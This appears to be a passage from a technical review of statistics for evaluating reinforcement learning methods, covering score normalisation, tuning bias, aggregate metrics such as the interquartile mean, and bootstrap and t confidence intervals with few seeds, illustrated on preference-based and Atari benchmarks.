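$$\frac{\text{SE}(\text{ratio})}{\text{ratio}} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{40}{810}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{60}{900}\right)^2} \approx 0.083$$

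so the standard error of the ratio is about 0.075. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to draw repeatedly from a method's own runs and recompute the average each time. Applied to the 810 alone, with the 900 treated as exact, it would give about 0.044. A claim that the method reaches 90% of what the true reward achieves would then look far more precise than it is. The remedy is to resample the reference runs as well.

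When all methods share a denominator on a task, an error in it multiplies their scores by the same factor, so it cannot change their order on that task. It can still change their order when scores are averaged across tasks, because each task's denominator determines how much that task weighs in the average. In this invented example, the reference return on task 1 is 900, and only the estimate for task 2 changes.

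| Method | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Mean score if the task 2 reference is 500 | Mean score if it is 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| B | 600 | 480 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Switching from the lower reference to the higher one moves the lead from B to A, although neither method's runs have changed. An uncertainty of this size is realistic, since five reference runs with a standard deviation of 220 give an average with a standard error of about 100.

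Some reference agents vary much more. On one of the offline Hopper datasets, Rajaram and colleagues' agents trained on the true reward averaged 80.8, with a total standard deviation of 44.5. Even with eight seeds, the standard error of that average could be as high as 15.7, or about a fifth of the average. They did not divide by this average. D4RL's reference values are the same for every paper, so new runs cannot shift the scale, but the choice of those values still affects how much each task counts.

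The formula in B-Pref also doesn't specify which algorithm's return to divide by. PEBBLE learns with SAC and PrefPPO with PPO. Suppose PEBBLE earns a return of 700 and PrefPPO earns 600, while SAC and PPO trained on the true reward earn 900 and 700. Dividing both by SAC's return puts PEBBLE ahead, 0.78 to 0.67. Dividing each by the return of its own algorithm puts PrefPPO ahead, 0.86 to 0.78. The first calculation compares how well the final policies perform, while the second compares how much each method loses by learning from preferences.

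### Tuning and the choice of seeds

Before the reported runs begin, researchers choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. Lee and colleagues tuned each method separately for each task. For example, they gave PEBBLE a learning rate five times higher on Walker-walk than on Quadruped-walk. For PrefPPO on the robot-arm tasks, they chose among four intervals between query sessions and five session sizes, or 20 combinations. They do not list the options they considered for PEBBLE, so readers cannot compare how much tuning the two methods received.

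When a method is tuned separately for each task, its scores measure how well it can do once someone has found good settings. They are weaker evidence of how well it would do on a new task, where the user would have to choose settings without a ground-truth reward to compare them by.

Tuning also creates the same upward bias as picking the best checkpoint. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an inequality. Let $\bar G_h$ be the average score measured for setting $h$ over a limited number of runs. Then

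$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar G_h\right] \ge \max_h \mathbb{E}\left[\bar G_h\right]$$

When a researcher tries several settings and reports the best measured score, that score is on average higher than the true performance of the best setting. If 20 settings all have a true average of 70 and a standard deviation of 12 between runs, and each gets three runs, the best measured average will be about 83. Trying more settings raises that number without improving the method. If researchers try 20 settings for a new method but copy one setting for the older method from an earlier paper, the new method starts with a lead of about 13 points, even if the two methods perform equally well.

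Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tested how tuned settings perform on new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where an agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a set height. The score is the number of steps this takes, so lower is better, and an episode ends after 500 steps. The table compares random search, which tries settings at random, with DEHB, which concentrates on settings that do well in short training runs.

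| Seeds per setting during tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With one to five tuning seeds, DEHB found the settings with the best tuning scores, but those settings did more than four times worse on new seeds. An average of 465 is close to the score for never reaching the goal. Random search found settings with slightly worse tuning scores that worsened much less on new seeds. Adding tuning seeds helped random search at first but did not help DEHB, so tuning on more seeds does not reliably fix the problem. The results come from a small task and vary widely between repetitions of the tuning, but they show that an excellent score on the tuning seeds can be almost useless for predicting performance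 on new seeds.

Choosing among finished runs has a similar effect. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the average of the best 5 out of 30 is about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean. On tasks that runs either solve or fail, selection can hide failure completely. If a method solves a task in only 30% of runs, 97% of 30-run experiments will include at least five successes, and the method will appear to always work if only the best five runs are counted. Patterson and colleagues compare this with experiments on rats, where researchers exclude some poor performers because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such prior knowledge to justify dropping a run.

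The standard remedy for tuning bias is to choose a setting using one group of seeds, run it again on new seeds, and report only the new runs. In the example with 20 equal settings, the new runs would average about 70 instead of 83. The reported score is then an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, as long as researchers report all the new runs and don't pick the best checkpoint afterwards.

Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds does not show whether it was the best one. Patterson and colleagues point out that 100 new runs can give a very precise average for a setting that won the first stage by luck, and that this average understates what the method can do. They suggest repeating both stages many times with fresh seeds, so that the spread of the results also includes the uncertainty from tuning. This takes far more computing time, and they regard the ordinary two-stage procedure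 as a reasonable start.

Using separate seeds for tuning and testing does not correct for unequal tuning effort either. A method tuned with a wider search may end up with settings that really are better, and it will keep that advantage on new seeds. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend giving the new method and its competitors the same tuning budget, and publishing the search ranges, the tuning seeds and the test seeds. Tuning budgets can differ widely in practice. The developers of one method for the Procgen video games used 810 training runs for tuning, while Eimer and colleagues' search programs generally matched or beat its results with at most 64.

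## Combining scores across tasks

After putting scores on a common scale, researchers still have to combine each method's scores into a single number, and the formula they choose can change which method ranks first. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) lists the formula, the data and the tuning budget as three choices that can have this effect.

### The main formulas

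With $x_{m,n}$ again the score of run $n$ on task $m$, let $\bar x_m$ be the average score on task $m$. The simplest summary is the mean of these task means:

$$\text{Mean} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bar x_m$$

Every run has the same weight, so a few tasks with very high scores can dominate the result. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the scores of four agents on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The agents averaged 6.35 on Boxing and 5.33 on Krull, which together make up 41% of the total across games. Their mean over all games is 1.10, which suggests better-than-human play, but they score below the human on 16 games.

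The median of the task means is the middle value once the tasks are in order of score, or the average of the two middle values if $M$ is even:

$$\text{Median} = \operatorname{median}(\bar x_1, \ldots, \bar x_M)$$

A few very high scores can't distort the median, but a method could score zero on almost half of the tasks without lowering it. Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, compared their method with an older one, SPR, on the same 26 games. Their method had a higher mean (0.753 vs. 0.704) but a slightly lower median (0.411 vs. 0.415). They gave the median little weight because it depended on the scores in just two games.

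The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the two. Researchers pool the runs from all tasks, sort the $MN$ scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \ldots \le x_{(MN)}$, and drop a quarter at each end. With $k$ equal to $MN/4$, rounded down,

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{MN-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{MN-k} x_{(i)}$$

The optimality gap measures how far runs fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1, so lower is better:

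$$\text{Optimality gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(\gamma - x_{m,n},\, 0)$$

A run above the target $\gamma$ contributes zero to the gap, so an outstanding score on one task cannot make up for a failure on another. If no run exceeds the target, as with success rates and a target of 1, the gap is $\gamma$ minus the mean and adds no information beyond the mean. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets when there is no obvious choice.

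A performance profile is a curve instead of a number. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that score above it:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. One freak run can move the curve by at most $1/MN$ at any threshold. If scores are never negative, the area under the curve equals the mean. A method whose curve is at least as high as another's everywhere also has a mean, IQM and optimality gap that are at least as good. On large suites, however, the curves usually cross. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison on 55 Atari games, a method called IQN did better than its rival Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above, and worse at lower ones.

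The invented table in the opening section, with three runs on each of four tasks, gives these values:

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median of task means | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| IQM | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A leads on every summary, but its lead is almost three times as large in IQM as in the mean. The IQM drops the three lowest of each method's twelve scores. B's three lowest scores are all from Sweep Into, so its IQM excludes the hardest task. A loses two Sweep Into runs and a poor run on Quadruped-walk, but keeps its best Sweep Into score of 0.80. The two IQMs therefore average over different mixtures of tasks. If A's best Sweep Into run had also failed, B would have the higher mean, but A would still lead in IQM by 0.80 to 0.72.

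### The evidence from Atari

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM mainly as a replacement for the median, which was the usual summary on Atari 100k. They repeatedly drew small sets from their 100 runs per game to measure how much a published result would change if someone reran the experiment.

The median score across tasks is biased when each task's mean is estimated from only a few runs. Even averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, it differs from the median that unlimited runs would give. For example, if three tasks have true means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and each estimated mean has a standard error of 0.1, the true median is 0.5. The estimated median is nearly always the lower of the two estimates around 0.5, which is 0.44 on average. If the first task's true mean were 0.9 instead, the estimated median would usually be the higher of the two and would average 0.56. More runs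 shrink the bias, but its size and direction depend on the method's scores, so it doesn't cancel when methods are compared.

On Atari 100k, SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100. This bias was more than a third of SPR's lead over DrQ, which was about 0.08 with the standard evaluation setting. Between 3 runs and 100, SPR's expected median changed by 0.05 and its expected interquartile mean (IQM) by only 0.006.

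The IQM was also much more precise than the median, so it needed far fewer runs to detect the same gain. Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With the median, they needed 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% gain and 100 runs to detect a 10% gain. Even when the two versions were identical, their medians could differ by 20% with 100 runs.

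Part of the explanation is the number of tasks that contribute to each summary. Suppose that each task has five runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that tasks differ so much in difficulty that their scores never overlap. The median then averages two task means, the IQM averages the middle half of them, and the mean averages all of them. Their standard errors are:

| Number of tasks | Median | IQM | Mean |
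|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| 26 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

With 26 tasks, the IQM is about 2.5 times as precise as the median. With four, it equals the median, and the mean is more precise. Real scores overlap, though, and some tasks are much noisier than others, so trimming can still help if most of the noise is in the scores it removes. Agarwal and colleagues cite John Tukey's result that trimmed means are more precise than the ordinary mean when extreme values are common, and less precise when the data are normally distributed. Their evidence from 26 games therefore does not establish that the IQM is precise for four tasks.

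### Trimming on a suite of four tasks

On a small suite, trimming can also remove the task that matters most. In this constructed example, all of a method's runs on a task have the same score:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Task 4 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| IQM | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.7125 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 | 0.40 | 0.2875 |

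Method A fails completely on task 4, where B gets halfway to the target. A's only advantage is 0.05 on task 2. B is well ahead on the mean and the optimality gap, but A is ahead on the IQM, because the IQM drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, which here are exactly the scores from tasks 4 and 1. B's IQM would stay at 0.675 for any task 4 score from 0 to 0.6. Additional runs would not fix this, because noise is not the cause.

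The performance profiles show why the mean and the IQM disagree. At thresholds below 0.5, all of B's runs score above the threshold, but only three quarters of A's do. Between 0.75 and 0.8, half of A's runs score above the threshold and a quarter of B's do. The curves coincide everywhere else. B's advantage has an area of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and A's has an area of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so B leads in the mean by 0.1125. The IQM favors A because it depends only on the part of the plot between heights of 25% and 75%, which contains all of A's advantage and none of B's.

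Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting the IQM together with intervals and performance profiles, and suggested the optimality gap and the probability of improvement for other aspects of performance. They also warned that the ranking of methods can depend on the metric. Anyone who followed all of this advice would notice A's failure on task 4. The original paper's tests of the IQM's bias and precision used 26 games. It also reported IQMs for smaller sets of tasks, the 16 games of Procgen and six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, but did not test the IQM's advantages on them.

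A larger suite reduces the problem without removing it. Lim and colleagues object that the IQM removes entire tasks when it is supposed to remove statistical anomalies, and their published averages for the 26 Atari games show this. Trimming the six highest and six lowest of those averages leaves a value of 0.65. The agents average less than 0.1 on each of the six lowest games, and doubling those scores would not change the result. The main difference is that 14 games remain, enough to represent a range of difficulties, whereas trimming a suite of four leaves only two tasks.

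Lim and colleagues also object that the optimality gap cannot register progress beyond the target. Their alternative is to split the games into a group where agents do well and a group where humans do well, and take the harmonic mean of the two group averages, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

$$\frac{2\,\mu_1\,\mu_2}{\mu_1 + \mu_2}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both averages are high. If one method scores 0.1 and 11 on two tasks and another scores 0.2 and 10, the first has the higher ordinary mean (5.55 versus 5.1). The second has the higher harmonic mean (0.39 versus 0.20) because its score on the hard task is twice as high. For the four Atari agents, the group averages are 2.01 and 0.19, and the harmonic mean is 0.34, far below the ordinary mean of 1.10.

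The harmonic mean has its own weaknesses. Researchers must decide which tasks belong in which group, and a group average near zero pulls the whole result close to zero. Lim and colleagues also use the paper to introduce a new agent that ranks first on their metric but second on the mean, IQM and optimality gap over all 26 games, which is a reason for caution about the metric. This does not affect their point about trimming, which readers can check from the scores.

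Pooled IQM remains common on Atari. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it for the main result, in which the new method scores 34% higher than a scaled-up older method. The paper also gives a performance profile and reports that the new method wins on 19 of 26 games, so readers can see whether the gain is widespread.

Trimming is less necessary on preference-based benchmarks than on Atari, where some methods have reached normalised scores above 50 on a single game, enough to dominate an untrimmed average. Success rates on robot-arm tasks can't exceed 1, and returns divided by those of an agent trained on the true reward seldom rise far above 1. Trimming the top quarter therefore removes scores that would barely distort the average, while trimming the bottom quarter can remove complete failures.

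### Trimming within one task

B-Pref instead calculates the IQM separately for each environment and teacher, from ten runs, and does not pool environments in its main results. Good results on easier tasks therefore cannot hide poor results on a hard one. Trimming removes the highest- and lowest-scoring runs within each task.

These separate IQMs do not give an overall ranking. Lee and colleagues conclude that PEBBLE outperforms PrefPPO in most environments, which is a count of wins. To give each method a single score, they would also have to decide how much weight to give each environment and teacher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) addresses a similar weighting problem with Atari games that have different numbers of modified versions. It averages the versions of each game before pooling the games, so that games with many versions do not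 get extra weight. The same step would help a preference-based study that tests one task with three query budgets and another with only one.

With few runs, the trimming rule can change the IQM. A quarter of ten runs is 2.5, so researchers who round down drop two runs at each end and average the other six. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for code written by language models, removes exactly a quarter from each end. With ten runs, this gives the third-lowest and third-highest half weight. With three runs, rounding down removes nothing, so the IQM is the ordinary mean, while the exact method gives the middle run two thirds of the weight.

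Tied scores cause another discrepancy. The formula in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* keeps every score from the first quartile to the third, including scores equal to either quartile. If four of twelve runs score zero, this formula keeps all four zeros, whereas dropping the three lowest runs leaves only one. Ties at zero are common when the score is a success rate, so papers need to state which rule they use.

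Other recent papers also trim within each environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared five methods with three seeds, then added six seeds in each of four environments to check that the differences were not due to chance. With nine seeds, they computed the interquartile mean (IQM) by dropping the two best and two worst runs and averaging the middle five. From the second round of preference collection onwards, their method's IQM was at least as high as every competitor's in all four environments. This is good evidence about typical runs. However, if a method failed in two of its nine runs, both scores would be dropped, and the failures could lower the IQM only by changing which five runs are averaged.

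*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the trimming at every time step of its learning curves. A run can drop out of the average during a bad stretch and return when it recovers, so the curve can look steadier than any single run. For its tables of final results, the paper averages each run over the last 10% of training before trimming, so a run that collapses near the end counts as one low score.

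Readers cannot calculate an IQM from a published mean and standard deviation. Both patterns suggested earlier for PEBBLE's five scores on Sweep Into match the published mean and standard deviation, but the IQM is about 430 if one run did far better than the rest and about 737 if two did.

### Whether failed runs should count

On a task that runs either solve or fail, give each solved run a score of 1 and each failed run a score of 0. With a large number of runs, the mean is the share that succeed, while the IQM distorts that share considerably:

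| Share of runs that succeed | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Because the IQM drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, a method that fails a quarter of the time has the same IQM as one that never fails, and a method that succeeds a quarter of the time looks no better than one that never does. The ten MountainCar runs described earlier averaged −144.9. Dropping the two lowest and two highest scores removes both failures and gives an IQM of about −134, which looks like the result of a method that always gets the car up the hill.

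Trimming failures can change a published ranking. *SUN* (2026) introduces a method for exploring environments and compares several versions of it with older methods. When the methods are ranked by how much of each environment they cover, one version comes second by IQM but fifth by median. It collapses with some seeds on the two hardest mazes, and on one of them its standard deviation is larger than its mean. AdaGoal, an older method that is weak but stable, ranks higher by median than by IQM. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer the IQM, because it describes typical performance without the influence of either extreme. That is reasonable for judging how well a typical run does, but someone who needs a method to work on hard mazes would see the same result as a reason against the IQM.

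*R2R2* (2026) argues against trimming. Training an agent many times on each piece of experience can cause some runs to collapse, and the paper proposes a way to stabilise such agents. The new method beats its competitors in IQM, but its lead is clearly larger in the mean. The paper concludes that the method helps mainly by preventing collapses, a benefit that the IQM hides. This explanation is plausible, but a few exceptionally high scores could also widen the lead in the mean. To distinguish the two, researchers can average the lowest quarter of the runs, a measure that Agarwal and colleagues suggest for progress on hard tasks. In the constructed example with four tasks, this average is 0 for method A and 0.5 for method B.

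There are arguments for leaving out failed runs. Patterson and colleagues note that an agent can get stuck through bad luck, and that the environment may be part of the cause, as when one endless episode takes up most of a run. But their remedy is to limit episode length, which prevents such failures without discarding results. Researchers may also want to know whether an idea can work at all before they make it reliable. A typical successful run is then informative, as long as the paper also reports how many runs failed.

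Failed runs are especially burdensome in preference-based learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the user can see from the reward that a run has failed and start again, losing only computing time. A user who teaches an agent through comparisons has to recognise the failure from the agent's behaviour and, with an online method, answer a new set of queries. A method that works 95% of the time may therefore be much more useful to them than one that works 75% of the time, even if their IQMs are equal.

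A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If all ten runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With five successes out of five, it could be as high as 45%. For readers who care about individual runs, Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which contain a stated share of all possible runs, such as 90%, with a stated level of confidence. They say that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even thirty can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed.

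### Choosing a summary

Each summary suits a different question:

| Question | Suitable summary | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the method do on average if all tasks matter equally? | Mean of task means | A few very high scores that make up for failures |
| What score does the method reach on at least half of the tasks? | Median of task means | Complete failure on almost half of the tasks |
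| How well does a typical run do on a large, varied suite? | Pooled IQM | The hardest and easiest tasks |
| How well does a typical run do on one particular task? | IQM within that task | Failures in up to a quarter of runs |
| How far do runs fall short of a required level? | Optimality gap | Progress beyond that level |
| How often does the method fail badly? | Performance profile at a low threshold | Which tasks the failures come from |

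For a preference-based suite of four tasks, the mean of task means is the safest single summary if the scores have a natural upper limit. The pooled IQM is a poor choice because it may leave out the hardest task. Researchers can also publish every score, since four tasks with ten runs each produce only 40 numbers per method. Readers can then calculate whichever summary fits their question and see which runs it leaves out.

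## Confidence intervals from a handful of runs

If a paper reports an overall mean of 0.74, new runs of the same method on the same tasks would give a somewhat different number. An error bar or a shaded band around a learning curve is meant to show how much the mean would vary from one set of runs to another. Papers use at least three different quantities for these bars and bands, and the widest can be four or more times as wide as the narrowest.

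### What a shaded band can stand for

The band may show the standard deviation of single runs, $s$, the standard error of their mean, $s/\sqrt{N}$, or a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of these intervals should contain the true mean, which is the average that unlimited runs would give. The percentage that actually contain it is called the coverage. If intervals labeled 95% have a coverage of 80%, they are too narrow.

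The textbook confidence interval for a mean is the $t$ interval:

$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The multiplier $t$ depends on the number of runs, because $s$ is itself an estimate and a poor one when runs are few. For 95% confidence it is 4.30 with three runs and 2.26 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as runs accumulate. PEBBLE's five runs on Walker-walk with 10% wrong labels, which averaged 864 with a standard deviation of 87, give three quite different bands:

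| Band | Range of returns |
|---|---|
| Mean ± one standard error | 825 to 903 |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 777 to 951 |
| 95% $t$ interval | 756 to 972 |

The relative widths of the bands also change with the number of runs. The next table gives the distance from the mean to the edge of each band, in standard deviations.

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% $t$ interval |
|---|---|---|---|
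| 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The confidence interval is wider than the standard deviation band with six runs or fewer, and narrower with seven or more. A reader who doesn't know which band a figure shows therefore can't judge by eye how uncertain the mean is.

Patterson and colleagues advise against plotting standard errors, because a band of one standard error is a confidence interval with a low confidence level that nobody chose. They put that level at 50% for ten runs, but the $t$ distribution gives 66% for ten runs and 58% for three. In each case, readers who mistake the band for a 95% interval will be far too confident.

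### The stratified bootstrap

The $t$ interval suits the plain mean of one task. For an interquartile mean or an optimality gap over several tasks there is no equally simple formula, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap, which works for any summary:

1. For each task, draw $N$ scores at random from that task's own $N$ scores. Draw with replacement, so that one run can appear several times and another not at all.
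2. Compute the summary from the resampled table of $M \times N$ scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times and keep every result.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

"Stratified" means drawing scores separately within each task. If researchers drew from all the scores at once, some resamples would contain mostly runs from easy tasks, and the interval would include variation that repeating the experiment could not produce. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 resamples for summaries such as the IQM and 2,000 for each point of a curve. More resamples make the percentiles more exact but add no information about the method.

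One task with three runs is small enough to work through by hand. In the invented table from the opening section, method A scored 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80 on Sweep Into. Three draws from three scores can come out in 27 equally likely orders, but only ten of the resulting sets are distinct:

| Resampled scores | Orders | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 | 3 | 0.27 |
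| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.60 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.80 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.80 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.60, 0.80, 0.80 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

The lowest mean has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is 0.10. By the same reasoning, the 97.5th percentile is 0.80, so the interval runs from the worst run to the best.

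Resampling all four tasks and averaging the task means gives an interval of about 0.64 to 0.84 for method A, whose overall mean was 0.74. Method B had a mean of 0.70 and much steadier runs, and its interval is about 0.68 to 0.72.

### Why three runs give intervals that are too narrow

With three runs on one task, the percentile interval always stretches from the lowest score to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it. If scores are as likely to fall above the true mean as below it, this happens with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$, so an interval labeled 95% covers the true mean only 75% of the time.

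For larger $N$, a normal approximation gives the width of the percentile interval relative to the $t$ interval:

$$\frac{\text{percentile width}}{t \text{ width}} \approx \frac{1.96}{t}\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

The square root appears because resampled scores vary around the sample mean, and the scores lie closer to that mean than to the true mean. With three runs, this makes the bootstrap's spread 18% too small. The factor $1.96/t$ appears because the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a normal curve lie 1.96 standard deviations from its centre, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for the chance that three runs have similar scores by luck.

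| Runs on one task | Distinct resamples | Width relative to the $t$ interval | Coverage if scores are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 126 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | about 69 billion | 91% | 93% |

Measurements on single Atari games agree with the direction of this calculation. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for one game's mean need at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and on many games coverage was still too low with 30 runs. Their scores were often skewed or fell into several groups, which makes coverage worse than it would be for normally distributed scores.

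### Why pooling many tasks helps

Confidence intervals are more reliable for a whole suite than for a single task. Agarwal and colleagues tested suite-level intervals by training DER 200 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k and treating the aggregate score over all 200 runs as the true value. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, computed a 95% interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. For the median and the interquartile mean (IQM), percentile intervals had close to 95% coverage with about ten or more runs per game. With three runs the intervals were too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that researchers with so few runs may need to set the nominal level above 95% to get true 95% coverage.

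They also tried three other ways to turn the resampled results into an interval. One corrects for both bias and skewness and is usually considered more accurate in theory, but the plain percentiles worked better with few runs.

Pooling helps because each task gives a separate estimate of how much runs vary. Three runs may have similar scores by luck on one game but are unlikely to on all 26, so the errors in the estimated spread largely cancel. The errors cancel less with four tasks. The table shows the expected coverage of a 95% percentile interval for the mean of task means, if scores are normal and all tasks are equally noisy.

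| Runs per task | 1 task | 4 tasks | 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 85% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 94% |

The bootstrap's spread is 18% too small on every task with three runs. Averaging over more tasks doesn't remove this error, so even an unlimited number of tasks would bring the coverage only to 89%.

Real four-task suites usually do worse than the middle column suggests, because their tasks are not equally noisy. In method A's invented results, Sweep Into contributes 69% of the variance of the overall mean and Quadruped-walk another 30%. The estimated uncertainty therefore depends almost entirely on the six runs from those two tasks, and is about as reliable as an estimate from 1.8 equally noisy tasks. The Atari check covers one algorithm on one large benchmark, so its rule of ten runs per task is not evidence that ten are enough for a preference-based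 method on B-Pref's four tasks.

Patterson and colleagues suggest treating a collection of related environments as one large environment, which is similar to pooling. Researchers can then do fewer runs in each environment and still have many in total. This works for a collection of twenty environments, but it helps little with four if one of them supplies most of the noise.

### When a $t$ interval is better, and when neither works

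Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap by default and the $t$ interval when a plot of the scores looks roughly normal. They reason that the bootstrap assumes less about the shape of the distribution but needs more runs to give a tight interval. This default is doubtful for one task with three or five runs, because the percentile bootstrap interval is then too narrow. A $t$ interval has the correct coverage if the scores are close to normal, but five points are too few to tell whether they are.

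A reader can compute the $t$ interval from a published mean, standard deviation and number of runs, whereas the bootstrap requires the individual scores. When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined results on the DeepMind Control Suite, they used the bootstrap for the methods whose developers had supplied individual runs. For three others, they used studentized intervals, which are of the $t$ type.

When scores are skewed, the $t$ interval can include impossible values. For PEBBLE's five runs on Sweep Into, with a mean of 850 and a standard deviation of 934, it extends from −310 to 2,010, although no run can score below zero. Its width still shows that five runs give a very imprecise estimate of the mean.

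Occasional failures are a more serious problem, because a handful of runs may include none of them. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, score very badly. Ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time. All ten of their runs went well, and four of the intervals they computed from those runs lay entirely above the true mean, which they had estimated from 250 runs.

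The sample Bernstein interval did contain the true mean. It makes very few assumptions about the distribution, but it covered most of the range of possible means. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm with this interval required as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the percentile bootstrap.

They found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, but that seems optimistic as a general rule. If 5% of runs fail, 36% of experiments with 20 runs will contain no failures, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

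Frequent failures can be just as misleading when there are very few runs. If a method solves a task in 80% of runs, 51% of three-run experiments contain no failure, as in the MountainCar example. If solved runs score 1 and failed runs score 0, the standard deviation in these experiments is zero, and both the $t$ interval and the bootstrap interval shrink to the single value 1.00, although the true mean is 0.80. Neither interval can therefore cover the true mean more than 49% of the time. An exact interval for the success rate works better for scores like these because it stays wide even when all three runs succeed.

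### How intervals narrowed over twenty seeds

Few groups have the resources to check how their intervals change as runs accumulate. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) could do so in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, because their simulator runs entirely on a graphics processor. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent has to earn reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The team trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks.

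The measure is half the width of the 95% confidence interval, expressed as a percentage of the mean over seeds and then averaged over the methods and over reward and cost. Across the tasks, it fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. At 22%, a method with an average reward of 100 has an interval from 78 to 122.

Much of this early gain comes from the $t$ multiplier. Going from three runs to five shrinks the standard error by 23%, but the multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.78. Together, these changes should make a $t$ interval a little less than half as wide. The measured fall from 40% to 22% is close to that.

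Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks, though they use ten for their main results. Whether the gain is small depends on what the interval is used for. If the standard deviation stays the same, going from five runs to ten narrows a $t$ interval by about 42%, for example from 22% to 13%. A 15% difference between two methods could therefore be visible with ten runs but not with five.

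The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the figure was about 5% on two navigation tasks, Point Goal and Point Circle, and about 30% on three others. On one of those three, Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk without putting certain feet down, it was 382% with two seeds. On the hardest tasks, the intervals were still about 30% with 20 seeds, although doubling the number of runs should narrow them by a third. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy.

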